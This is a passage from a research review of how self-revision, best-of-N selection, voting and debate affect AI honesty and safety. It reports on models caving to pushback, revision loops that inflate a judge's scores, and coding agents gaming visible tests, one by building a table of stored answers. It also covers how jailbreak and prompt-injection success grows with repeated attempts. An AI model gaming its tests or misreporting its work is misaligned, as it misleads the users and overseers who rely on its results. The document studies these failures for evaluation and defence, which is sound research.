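A model may also abandon a correct answer because a user objects. *Are You Sure?* (2023) showed that challenging a model's answer lowers its performance. Whether this is dishonest depends on why the model changed its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a right answer when the user offers no new information from correcting a wrong one when the user offers evidence. An honest model should rarely do the first and often do the second, but training a model not to give in to unsupported objections can also make it worse at correcting its mistakes when shown evidence.

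*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) measured both on borderline questions and varied whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning and answer:

| Advice to the model | Outcome | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, no argument | Right answers lost | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Wrong answer, false argument | Right answers lost | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Right answer, no argument | Wrong answers corrected | 80.2% | 23.3% |

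Seeing its earlier answer made the model less likely to change it, whether it was right or wrong. Self-revision always shows the model its draft, so it should preserve many right answers and many wrong ones. Arguments could still change the model's answer. Even with the earlier answer in view, a true argument for the right answer corrected 71.4% of errors. A confident but false self-criticism is therefore particularly dangerous, because it gives the model the kind of argument that can change its answer.

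The length of the reply matters too. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which wrong answers the model would correct under pushback, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe did better than chance when replies were cut off at 96 tokens, but mostly didn't at 1,024 tokens. Short replies may therefore reflect a general readiness to change the answer, while longer ones may let the model treat right and wrong answers differently. Tests that cut replies short could make models look more easily swayed than they are in normal use.

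A model can also lose accuracy without becoming less honest, because declining to answer fails the user but doesn't affirm a falsehood. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models had documents that supported the right answer, and a user insisted on a different one. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Of the 468 questions that gpt-oss had answered correctly without the pressure, it adopted the user's answer on 19 and declined to answer on 34.

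### Critique aimed at honesty

Ho and Fan (2025), in *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement*, told models to look for dishonesty, much as Bai and colleagues told theirs to look for harm. They used 930 questions on which an honest model should admit a limit, such as having no live data or being unable to see. Each of ten models answered, listed what was confusing or missing, and then wrote an improved answer. In a further round, the model scored that answer for honesty, guidance and the suitability of its solution, and made small corrections.

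GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own. The first revision raised the share it considered honest from 67.1% to 96.6% for GPT-4o and from 42.4% to 63.5% for Llama 3 8B. For the self-critique round, Ho and Fan report only a combined score for honesty and helpfulness, which rose by another 1.4–4.3%. GPT-4o's average, for example, went from 8.63 to 8.75 out of ten. The extra round may have made the answers more honest, more helpful or just closer to the judge's criteria, which the critique prompt largely repeats. The scores that models gave themselves don't show which of these happened, because a model can overrate its own revisions.

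This test measures honesty by whether a model admits its limits, so a model that added a disclaimer to every answer would do well. Detecting that would take ordinary questions that the model can answer, just as detecting over-refusal takes harmless requests. Unlike the MASK benchmark, the test also doesn't compare a model's statements with its beliefs. Revision could fail on MASK for the reason that Kim and colleagues found with jailbreaks: if the instruction to mislead is still in the prompt, the model may recognise the lie when it criticises its answer, then repeat it in the rewrite.

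## When does self-revision turn into reward hacking?

Self-revision turns into reward hacking when drafts satisfy the critic more without getting better for the reader. Suppose a judge model scores a personal essay 6 out of 10, with the comment that it needs more vivid detail. The author model adds some, and the judge raises the score to 7 with the same comment. After five rounds, the essay scores 9 but has far too many adjectives. This is in-context reward hacking, and it is similar to what happens in best-of-N selection beyond the hacking threshold. The model's weights stay the same, and only the text it reads before writing each draft changes.

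### How feedback accumulates

In best-of-N selection, a response that fools the scorer has to appear complete in a single sample. A revision loop can build one piece by piece. Suppose a draft fools the judge only if it has three particular features, and a single sample has each of them with a 10% chance, independently. The chance that at least one of 20 samples has all three is

1 − (1 − 0.1³)^20 = 0.02.

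Now suppose the model revises one draft 20 times. Each round has a 10% chance of adding one missing feature, which the model keeps because the judge praises it. The final draft has a 32% chance of containing all three features. Real improvements accumulate the same way, which is why people use revision.

When a system revises its own instructions, an exploit can also affect every later answer that uses them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that repeatedly rewrote its instructions to raise a judge's score. One rewrite adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

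Independent sampling sometimes finds more exploits than revision. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares methods of finding loopholes in rules. In historical regulations, best-of-N found 53.8% of the loopholes and iterative prompting found 42.8%. Best-of-N also found more in fictional rules (60.6% versus 50.9%) but slightly fewer in synthetic ones (44.2% versus 46.5%). Best-of-N may have an advantage because each new sample starts afresh, while a revised draft tends to stay close to the previous one.

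### The essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (July 2024), Pan, He and colleagues reported what they describe as the first case of a revision loop in which a judge model's scores diverged from human scores, although the judge and the human graders used the same criteria. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. A judge model scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. An author model then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original. GPT-3.5 was both judge and author in one set of runs, and GPT-4 was both in another.

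The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, and three of them graded each version. No grader saw two versions from the same run, so nobody could reward an essay for having improved. As a control, an "offline" judge also scored the essays. It was the same model with the same criteria, but it was given one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the human graders did, and its scores stayed high in the last round while theirs fell. The two agreed only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. On depth, detail and style, the human graders saw either no further improvement after the first round or a decline in the last few rounds.

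### Why shared history mattered

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge received. With GPT-3.5, the gap between judge and human scores was clear when both received one earlier round, and larger when both received three. When one received one round and the other received three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because the unequal settings included more history than the setting with one round each.

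Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge based on the same model misread the grading criteria in the same ways, and that a shared history pushes both towards the same mistakes. But if the essays had exploited a weakness in GPT-3.5's grading, the offline judge should have overrated them too, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The conversation must therefore have contributed to the inflated scores, perhaps because it showed the judge that the author had followed its advice. The conversation can't be the whole explanation either, since a judge that saw three rounds didn't clearly inflate its scores when the author saw only one. With only 23 essays per setting, the experiment could also have missed a moderate gap.

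Later work confirms that information about a text's history can change a judge's score for it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4, seven of the models gave lower scores on average. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. In a follow-up test, telling the judge to disregard the extra information didn't reduce the effect. The experiment used only low earlier scores and found lower ratings, so it doesn't reproduce the inflation in the essay experiment. It is still a good reason for operators to have a judge score each draft in a fresh conversation.

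GPT-4 also gave higher scores than the human raters did, but the gap was smaller than GPT-3.5's, and the human scores for GPT-4's later essays rose. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a stronger model may be less likely to overlook the same flaws in both writing and judging, or it may understand the criteria better.

### When the score leaves something out

A loop can also do harm when the score measures what it should. Pan and colleagues describe another 2024 study, led by a different researcher named Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets also became more toxic, according to simulated human readers.

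In the essay experiment, the judge's scores stopped matching the quality they were meant to measure. In the tweet experiment, engagement may really have increased, but nothing in the loop discouraged toxicity. An operator who tracks only engagement would count the tweet experiment as a success, so it's important to also measure qualities that the feedback doesn't cover.

### Coding agents that optimise for visible tests

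Coding agents now run much longer loops of editing a program, testing it and editing it again. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of such loops with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. One part used 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which the agent tries to write faster versions of small programs that run on graphics chips. Over 100 steps, the agent could see how fast its program ran in isolation. The researchers then put the program into a full AI model and measured whether that model trained faster.

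In 73.8% of the KernelBench runs, the visible speed improved but the real task did not. On ten scheduling, packing and similar problems from ALE-Bench, this happened in 46.8% of runs. On KernelBench, the gap between the success rates on the visible measure and on the real task grew as the loop ran longer, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

Some of these programs were exploits, such as ones that switched off calculations needed for training or worked only for a narrow range of inputs. Others may have been real improvements that were too small to measure. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which measurement noise can easily hide. The 73.8% is therefore a good estimate of how often the visible score was misleading, but it probably overstates how often cheating occurred.

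*SpecBench* itself has 30 larger tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the task description requires. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of the three search methods that controlled the loop. One of those methods revises a single program and returns the last version, so a large gap can appear without any selection among candidates. The gap was usually smaller for stronger models and larger for longer programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks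 with one over 25,000 lines.

Selecting answers by their visible test scores can make reward hacking worse. In one run, Codex had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search returned the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

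Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Calling this "reward hacking" stretches the term, because a program can fail a hard test without the agent having gamed an easier one. The results over time are closer to the usual meaning, since more search steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and the worst cases often got worse.

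Adding visible tests that combined features helped on some tasks but not others. The average gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but one gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

### Asking the agent to look for its own shortcuts

In the earlier study, Zhao and colleagues tried a self-critique step called retrospection. The model reviewed the history of its edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the test. If so, the system added a warning to later prompts, but the score that guided the search stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of runs that improved the visible score but not the real one:

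| When the model reviewed its history | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing each new best score worked best on KernelBench and worst on ALE-Bench. It's hard to see why a review after 15% of steps should help when reviews after 10% and 20% did not. The ALE-Bench figures come from only ten problems, so a few of them could account for much of the variation. An operator could not rely on a setting chosen from these results to work on a new task.

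### Feedback that is wrong

A model may also revise a correct answer to match a mistaken test. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each, so that no correct program could pass them. After every attempt, the model saw one test it had failed. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate as they revised. Claude's accuracy kept falling from round to round, although it rose when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit a wrong test and change it back when it next saw a correct one.

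The models rarely hardcoded the test's wrong answer. More often, they treated their original reading of the problem as mistaken and solved a different problem. This looks more like misplaced trust in the tests than gaming, and a model that ignored its users' tests would have other problems. But the user still ends up with a program that passes more of the visible tests and does the wrong thing.

Training can make this much worse or much better. Reinforcement learning on programming problems raised the number of such errors by Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855, while including examples with wrong tests in the training lowered it to 85. Over eight rounds of revision in which some tests were wrong, the model trained on these examples improved from 47.7% to 50.5%, and the one trained without them fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. However, the model trained on these examples did slightly worse on a separate benchmark,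 apparently because it had become more reluctant to accept feedback on hard problems. Training models to resist unsupported objections from users can have a similar drawback.

### Does repeated revision make code less secure?

Security is easy to lose in revision because a program can pass all its functional tests without it. Shukla, Syed and colleagues (2025) reported 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds of AI revisions meant to improve code. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise programs for ten rounds. An automatic scanner found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the 96 revision sequences. The rate was 52.8% when GPT-4o was told to add features and 28.6% when it was told to improve security. These rates are best read as approximate, because the rates for the four kinds of instruction average 41.0% rather than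 43.7%.

Three other models had much lower rates, but the researchers counted only serious vulnerabilities for these. The number of serious vulnerabilities increased in 10.5% of sequences for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. On average, revision slightly reduced the number for Claude and DeepSeek.

A scanner also misses some damage. When asked to simplify a program, one model deleted the function that checked user input, and the scanner reported no problem. So Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 review GPT-5-Nano's programs for hidden weaknesses. Self-critique made almost no difference: weaknesses increased in 12.5% of sequences with no protection and in 10.4% with Self-Refine's loop of criticism and rewriting. The figure was 20.8% when the system rejected every revision that added a vulnerability the scanner could detect. The researchers suggest that passing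 the scan encouraged riskier changes. However, the percentages fit 96 sequences per method, which would mean 20 sequences got worse with the scanner and 12 with no protection, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers' own system identifies the parts of a program that protect it and rejects revisions that remove them, which lowered the figure to 2.1%.

Revision can improve security on average when the feedback is about security. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied 5,968 sequences in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services and revised them using a security scanner's error messages. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% after three rounds. But among revisions with scans from before and after, 24.8% caused at least one previously passing check to fail.

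Under a stricter definition, the figure drops to 5.2%, and Agyekum and Santos regard most of the difference as a measurement artefact. But the stricter definition excludes cases where a check fails for one part of the system and still passes for another. In their example, two storage areas are encrypted and a revision leaves one of them unencrypted. That is a real flaw, so the true rate is probably between the two figures.

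They recommend stopping after three rounds because the pass rate hardly rose in the fourth and fell to 82.6% in the fifth. But files that pass every check leave the loop early, so the averages for later rounds cover harder cases. This, rather than the extra revision, could explain the fall. Instead of relying on a fixed number of rounds, an operator can scan every version and keep the most secure one that still works, though this protects only against flaws the scanner can detect.

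## How does jailbreak success grow with the number of attempts?

An attacker who can query a system many times needs only one harmful answer. If a request has probability p of producing a harmful answer on each independent attempt, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The attack success rate at N is the average of this probability over the requests in a test. If every request had p = 0.01, the rate would be 63% after 100 attempts and practically 100% after 1,000.

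Jailbreak success rises much more slowly with the number of attempts than it would if every request were equally easy to break. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found that attack success rose roughly as a power law in the number of attempts on models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. If every request had been equally easy to break, the rate would have reached 99.5% after only 1,000 attempts.

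### Why growth slows down

The easy requests break early, and the ones that remain are harder than average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that each harmful request has its own p, and that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

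p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1),

where α controls the shape near 0 and β the shape near 1.

After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Near zero the density behaves like p^(α − 1), so the share of requests with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). For large N, this gives

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. The left tail of the distribution, meaning the requests that almost never work, therefore determines how fast the attack success rate grows. This agrees with the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted, as long as the success rate is fairly high.

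In practice, a researcher makes n attempts on every request, estimates α from the number of successes on each, and uses the measured rate at n to eliminate C:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimate. Suppose jailbreaks succeed on half of the requests within 100 attempts and α = 0.3. At 1,000 attempts, (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.50, so the share of requests that still haven't been jailbroken halves to about 25%, and the success rate rises to about 75%. If every request had the same chance p of being jailbroken on each attempt, the success rate would be 99.9%. Reaching 95% would take about 215,000 attempts with α = 0.3, compared with 432 if p were the same for every request.

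A larger α means faster growth. Feng and colleagues write the reverse in one passage, but that contradicts their formula. They also stress that α depends on the attack, the judge and the set of requests as well as the model.

### How good are the forecasts?

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true p.

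The simpler method fails on requests that didn't produce a jailbreak in the first 100 attempts, because it assumes they never will. If each attempt at a request has a 0.2% chance of success, there is an 82% chance that the first 100 all fail, but an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds.

The average error looks a little better than it should because five of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge were easy cases, with true success rates above 98% at 1,000 attempts. In the other seven, SABER's average error was still much smaller than the simpler method's, at 2.3 points compared with 17.2.

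SABER underestimated attack success in nine of the twelve combinations, by as much as 6 points, which made the models look safer than they were. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the growth is a true power law, because the exponent kept rising with N in tests on small open models. A rising exponent would make SABER underestimate success at larger N, which is consistent with its errors.

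The Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is repeated enough times. If some never do, the success rate levels off at the share of requests that can succeed. Feng and colleagues provide a version of the formula for this case, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds with probability 0.0001 per attempt, since the second will usually show no successes either. The difference hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 attempts but does affect one for a million.

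SABER predicts how many requests the judge will flag, so it also cannot correct the judge's false alarms, which add up over repeated attempts. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other, a difference much larger than SABER's typical error. In Biroli's human audit of replies from one small model, people confirmed only 14% of one judge's flags as harmful, compared with 79% of another's. Hughes and colleagues had people review every flagged reply, which is expensive but matters more as N grows.

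The analysis so far treats attempts as independent draws. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which is more relevant to recent models, covers four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the successful ones came from attackers that adapted to earlier replies. For an adaptive attacker, the per-attempt success probability p can rise from one attempt to the next, so a forecast based on the first few attempts could be far too low.

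### Rankings can reverse

The attack that works best on the first attempt may not be the best after many. In one comparison of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that the attack with the lower success rate on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other.

The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose model A always gives a harmful answer to 10% of requests and never to the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of giving one on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, A's rate of harmful answers is ten times B's. After 100 attempts per request, A has given harmful answers to the same 10% of requests, and B to about 63%. A developer who compares the models using one attempt per request would choose B, which is the right choice only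 if attackers give up quickly.

### Repeated attempts against a system that votes

Suppose the system takes a majority vote over five samples for each query, and the attacker sees only the winning reply. If V is the probability that the vote returns a harmful answer, then the probability that at least one of N queries succeeds is 1 − (1 − V)^N.

If each sample has probability p = 0.2 of being harmful, the binomial formula gives a probability of V = 0.058 that a majority of the five samples are harmful. An attacker who makes ten queries then succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 89% without voting. Voting protects much more when harmful samples are rare. At p = 0.01, an attacker needs about 69 queries for a 50% chance of success without voting, but about 70,000 with it, because at least three of the five samples in the same query must be harmful.

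If p is above one half, voting helps the attacker. At p = 0.6, voting raises the chance of success from 60% to 68% with one query and from 84% to 90% with two. The difference soon disappears with more queries, since an attack with p = 0.6 succeeds within a few tries even without voting.

Voting also slows the growth of jailbreak success across a varied set of requests. For small p, V is about 10p³, so a request is likely to remain unbroken after N queries if its p is below roughly (10N)^(−1/3). Under the Beta distribution, the share of unbroken requests falls as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α). With α = 0.3, ten times as many queries would break only about a fifth of the remaining requests, instead of half.

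These calculations assume that p stays the same across attempts on a request. An attacker who changes the prompt may find one that works nearly every time. If a fifth of the attacker's prompts always work and the rest never do, the average p is still 0.2, but voting doesn't lower the success rate, and an attacker who tries ten prompts succeeds 89% of the time. To usually beat a majority vote, the attacker has to find a prompt that draws harmful answers more than half the time.

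The evidence is limited. When Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had already worked once, about 20% of the replies were harmful. If every prompt had a 20% chance of producing a harmful reply, a majority vote over five replies would return a harmful answer 5.8% of the time. But the same average could come from a few very reliable prompts and many weak ones. The vote could then return a harmful answer as much as 24% of the time, slightly more often than a single reply would.

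### Repeated attempts against selection and revision

With best-of-N selection, the attacker's success rate depends on how the scorer ranks harmful answers. Suppose the system draws five samples per query, each harmful with probability p = 0.2, and the attacker makes ten queries. If the scorer always ranks safe answers first, the attacker gets at least one harmful answer only 0.3% of the time. If the scores are unrelated to safety, the rate is 89%, the same as with single samples. If the scorer always ranks harmful answers first, success is almost certain.

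The earlier example of a scorer with a rare blind spot is more realistic. That scorer ranks most unsafe samples last, but it ranks 2% of all samples, which are also unsafe, above every safe one. With five samples per query, ten queries succeed 64% of the time. This is almost exactly the chance that at least one of the 50 samples falls in the blind spot, so selection gives no protection against those samples even though the attacker sees only ten replies. Attacks succeed more often if the operator increases N. With 100 samples per query, two queries succeed 98% of the time.

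With self-revision, p is the probability that the final draft is unsafe. If each round makes 5% of safe drafts unsafe and repairs half of the unsafe ones, four rounds lower p in the running example from 0.20 to 0.095. The chance that at least one of ten queries succeeds is then 63%.

Revision can make attacks much more likely to succeed on requests that the model almost always refuses. At p = 0.001, the chance that at least one of ten queries succeeds is 1% without revision. One round of the same revision raises the chance per query to about 5%, and the chance over ten queries to 40%. If a (the chance that revision makes a safe draft unsafe) is the same for every request, no request keeps a p close to zero, so the distribution of p loses the left tail that slows the attacker down.

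An operator can avoid this by revising only drafts that a filter flags, as Kim and colleagues did. If the filter catches every unsafe draft and revision repairs 93% of them, p falls from 0.2 to 0.014, and at least one of ten queries succeeds 13% of the time. The drafts that revision fails to repair would probably cluster on particular requests, so the real rate could be lower on most requests and much higher on a few.

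These results for voting, selection and revision come from formulas, not measurements. Biroli's data could be used to test the prediction about voting, because it includes 300 replies to each of 100 versions of every request. A researcher could divide the replies to each version into 60 groups of five, take a majority vote in each group, and compare the success rates with and without the vote. The models are small and open, so the result might not hold for commercial systems, but the test would show how often an attacker finds prompts with p above one half.

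### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, give success rates at several numbers of attempts for prompt injection, but not for jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The same statistics of repeated attempts apply to both attacks, but a model can resist one better than the other.

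Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best result for another company's model was 9.2% after 15 attempts, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most others were between 24% and 53%.

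The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a few more successes would have changed them considerably. They also describe a product rather than a single model, because in 23% of the runs a safety classifier passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

At rates this low, success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, whether or not the scenarios are equally hard. Differences between scenarios are clearer in older results with higher rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario, the rate would have grown from 4.7% to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan has since changed the scenarios and attacks, so the drop from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1 isn't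 a reliable measure of progress.

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported similar figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With the safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. According to VentureBeat, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 gave no success rates by number of attempts. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra does give results by number of attacks, but it reports the defender's success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate for the same number of attempts.

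The card for Fable 5.1 also includes tests in which an automated attacker, trained on the test scenarios, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic ran these with and without probes, which check incoming material for hidden instructions:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, original attacker, no probes | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5, original attacker, probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
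| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker, no probes | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker, probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

If every scenario had the same 2.68% chance per attempt, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken at least 38 of the 40, but they broke only 27. The table also shows why a safeguard needs to be tested with more than one attempt per scenario. Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the successful attempts but protected only two more scenarios, compared with 16 more against the original attacker.

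The Fable 5.1 rows again reflect the older model behind it, Opus 4.8, more than Fable 5.1 itself. In the test without probes, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the November card for Fable 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

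Anthropic considers 200 attempts per scenario a generous allowance, since real attackers usually can't practise on their target system and risk detection with each attempt. An operator can limit N by blocking an account after ten suspicious queries, but an attacker with many accounts can raise it again.

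## Which method is safest at an equal sampling budget?

Most of the experiments described so far tested one method at a time, with different models, prompts and judges, so comparing their results doesn't show which method is safest. That requires running the methods on the same requests with the same budget. Researchers have done this for accuracy. For example, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that majority voting over parallel samples beat repeated revision on the 30 questions of a 2025 mathematics competition. Direct comparisons of safety are much rarer, and none of those below includes all three methods.

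### Revision and debate with 16 answers each

Yang, Yi and colleagues compared self-revision with multi-agent debate, in which several models, or several copies of one model, answer a prompt, read one another's answers and write new ones. On maths problems they also tested majority voting, which usually did best. With 16 answers per problem, Qwen2.5-3B solved 72.1% of one problem set with voting, 69.2% to 72.0% with debate, depending on the number of agents, and 59.4% with self-revision.

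The safety experiment, which used harmful prompts, didn't include voting, so it doesn't compare revision with parallel sampling. The closest thing to parallel sampling is the first round of a debate, where the agents answer independently. One of them then acts as judge and picks an answer "based on majority and adequacy".

The researchers used 37 prompts from the Anthropic Harmful Prompts collection, plus 50 English and 50 Korean prompts from MultiJail. Self-revision produced one draft and up to 15 revisions. The debates had two agents for eight rounds, four agents for four rounds, or eight agents for two rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the choice of cut-off between the two hardly mattered because most scores were close to 0 or 1.

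With Qwen2.5-3B, debate and self-revision both gave more harmful answers than a single reply did, and self-revision was the worse of the two. With the largest model tested, which has 14 billion parameters, debate among copies of the model was safer than a single reply. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first round, in which most of the agents already resisted the attack. The benefit therefore seems to come more from having several independent answers than from the discussion. Discussion can also do harm. Two attacks on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded after every agent had initially resisted them.

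Debates between different models were safer. When Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B debated in various combinations, the attack success rate usually approached that of the safest model, and the pair of Qwen and Llama had an even lower rate. Changing which model acted as judge made little difference. Yang and colleagues found that copies of one model tend to adopt each other's unsafe but helpful answers, while a different model can offer a safe answer that the others adopt.

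These results are useful mainly for their direction, because with 37 prompts a single changed verdict moves the rate by 2.7 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they matched the number of answers but not the computation. In the second round of a debate with eight agents, each agent reads eight earlier answers, or 64 in total, while fifteen rounds of self-revision involve reading only 15.

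### Revision, debate and independent samples on the same requests

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full comparison. It tested two groups of three open models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three rounds of revision or debate, and used the safety classifier Llama Guard to judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for the group made up of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The majority voting figure is calculated from the paper's results.

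| Method | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| One answer | 44.4 |
| Three independent samples, average | 42.8 |
| Majority vote of three (calculated) | 42.9 |
| Best of three, scorer always favours safe | 32.4 |
| Best of three, scorer always favours unsafe | 53.1 |
| Self-revision without guidance | 37.0 |
| Self-revision with written safety principles | 8.3 |
| Debate among the three models | 34.7 |
| Debate with an added questioner | 28.9 |

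Asad and colleagues call their independent samples "best-of-N", but they didn't use a scorer. They report how often all three samples were unsafe, how often at least one was, and the average. The first two figures are the risks with the best and worst possible scorers. The risk under a majority vote follows from all three. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the shares of requests with exactly one, two and three unsafe samples. Three times the average is q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃. Subtracting the share with at least one unsafe sample (q₁ + q₂ + q₃) and the share with three (q₃) leaves q₂ + q₃, which is the share on which an unsafe answer wins the vote:

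3 × 42.8 − 53.1 − 32.4 = 42.9.

Voting would therefore have made almost no difference on average. The risk would have risen by 3 points for Gemma, fallen by nearly 3 for Qwen and barely changed for DeepSeek. A perfect scorer would have reduced the risk only to 32.4%, because all three samples were unsafe for that share of requests.

Revision guided by safety principles did much better than any choice among three samples could, but its reported unsafe rate of 8.3% needs some caution. Asad and colleagues define this rate as an average over all three rounds, not the rate for the final answer. If the first answer were an ordinary one, unsafe 44.4% of the time, the average would be at least 14.8% even if both revisions were always safe. The reported figure is lower, so either the researchers left out the first draft or the model saw the principles before writing it. In the second case, putting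 the principles in the prompt might have brought much of the benefit without any revision.

The ranking also changed with the prompts. On CoSafe, a collection of dialogues in which the harmful request is less direct, the same three models gave unsafe answers 8.1% of the time with one answer, 7.9% with unguided revision and 11.2% with guided revision. Guided revision, the safest of the three methods on HarmBench, was therefore the least safe on CoSafe. The other group of models showed the same reversal.

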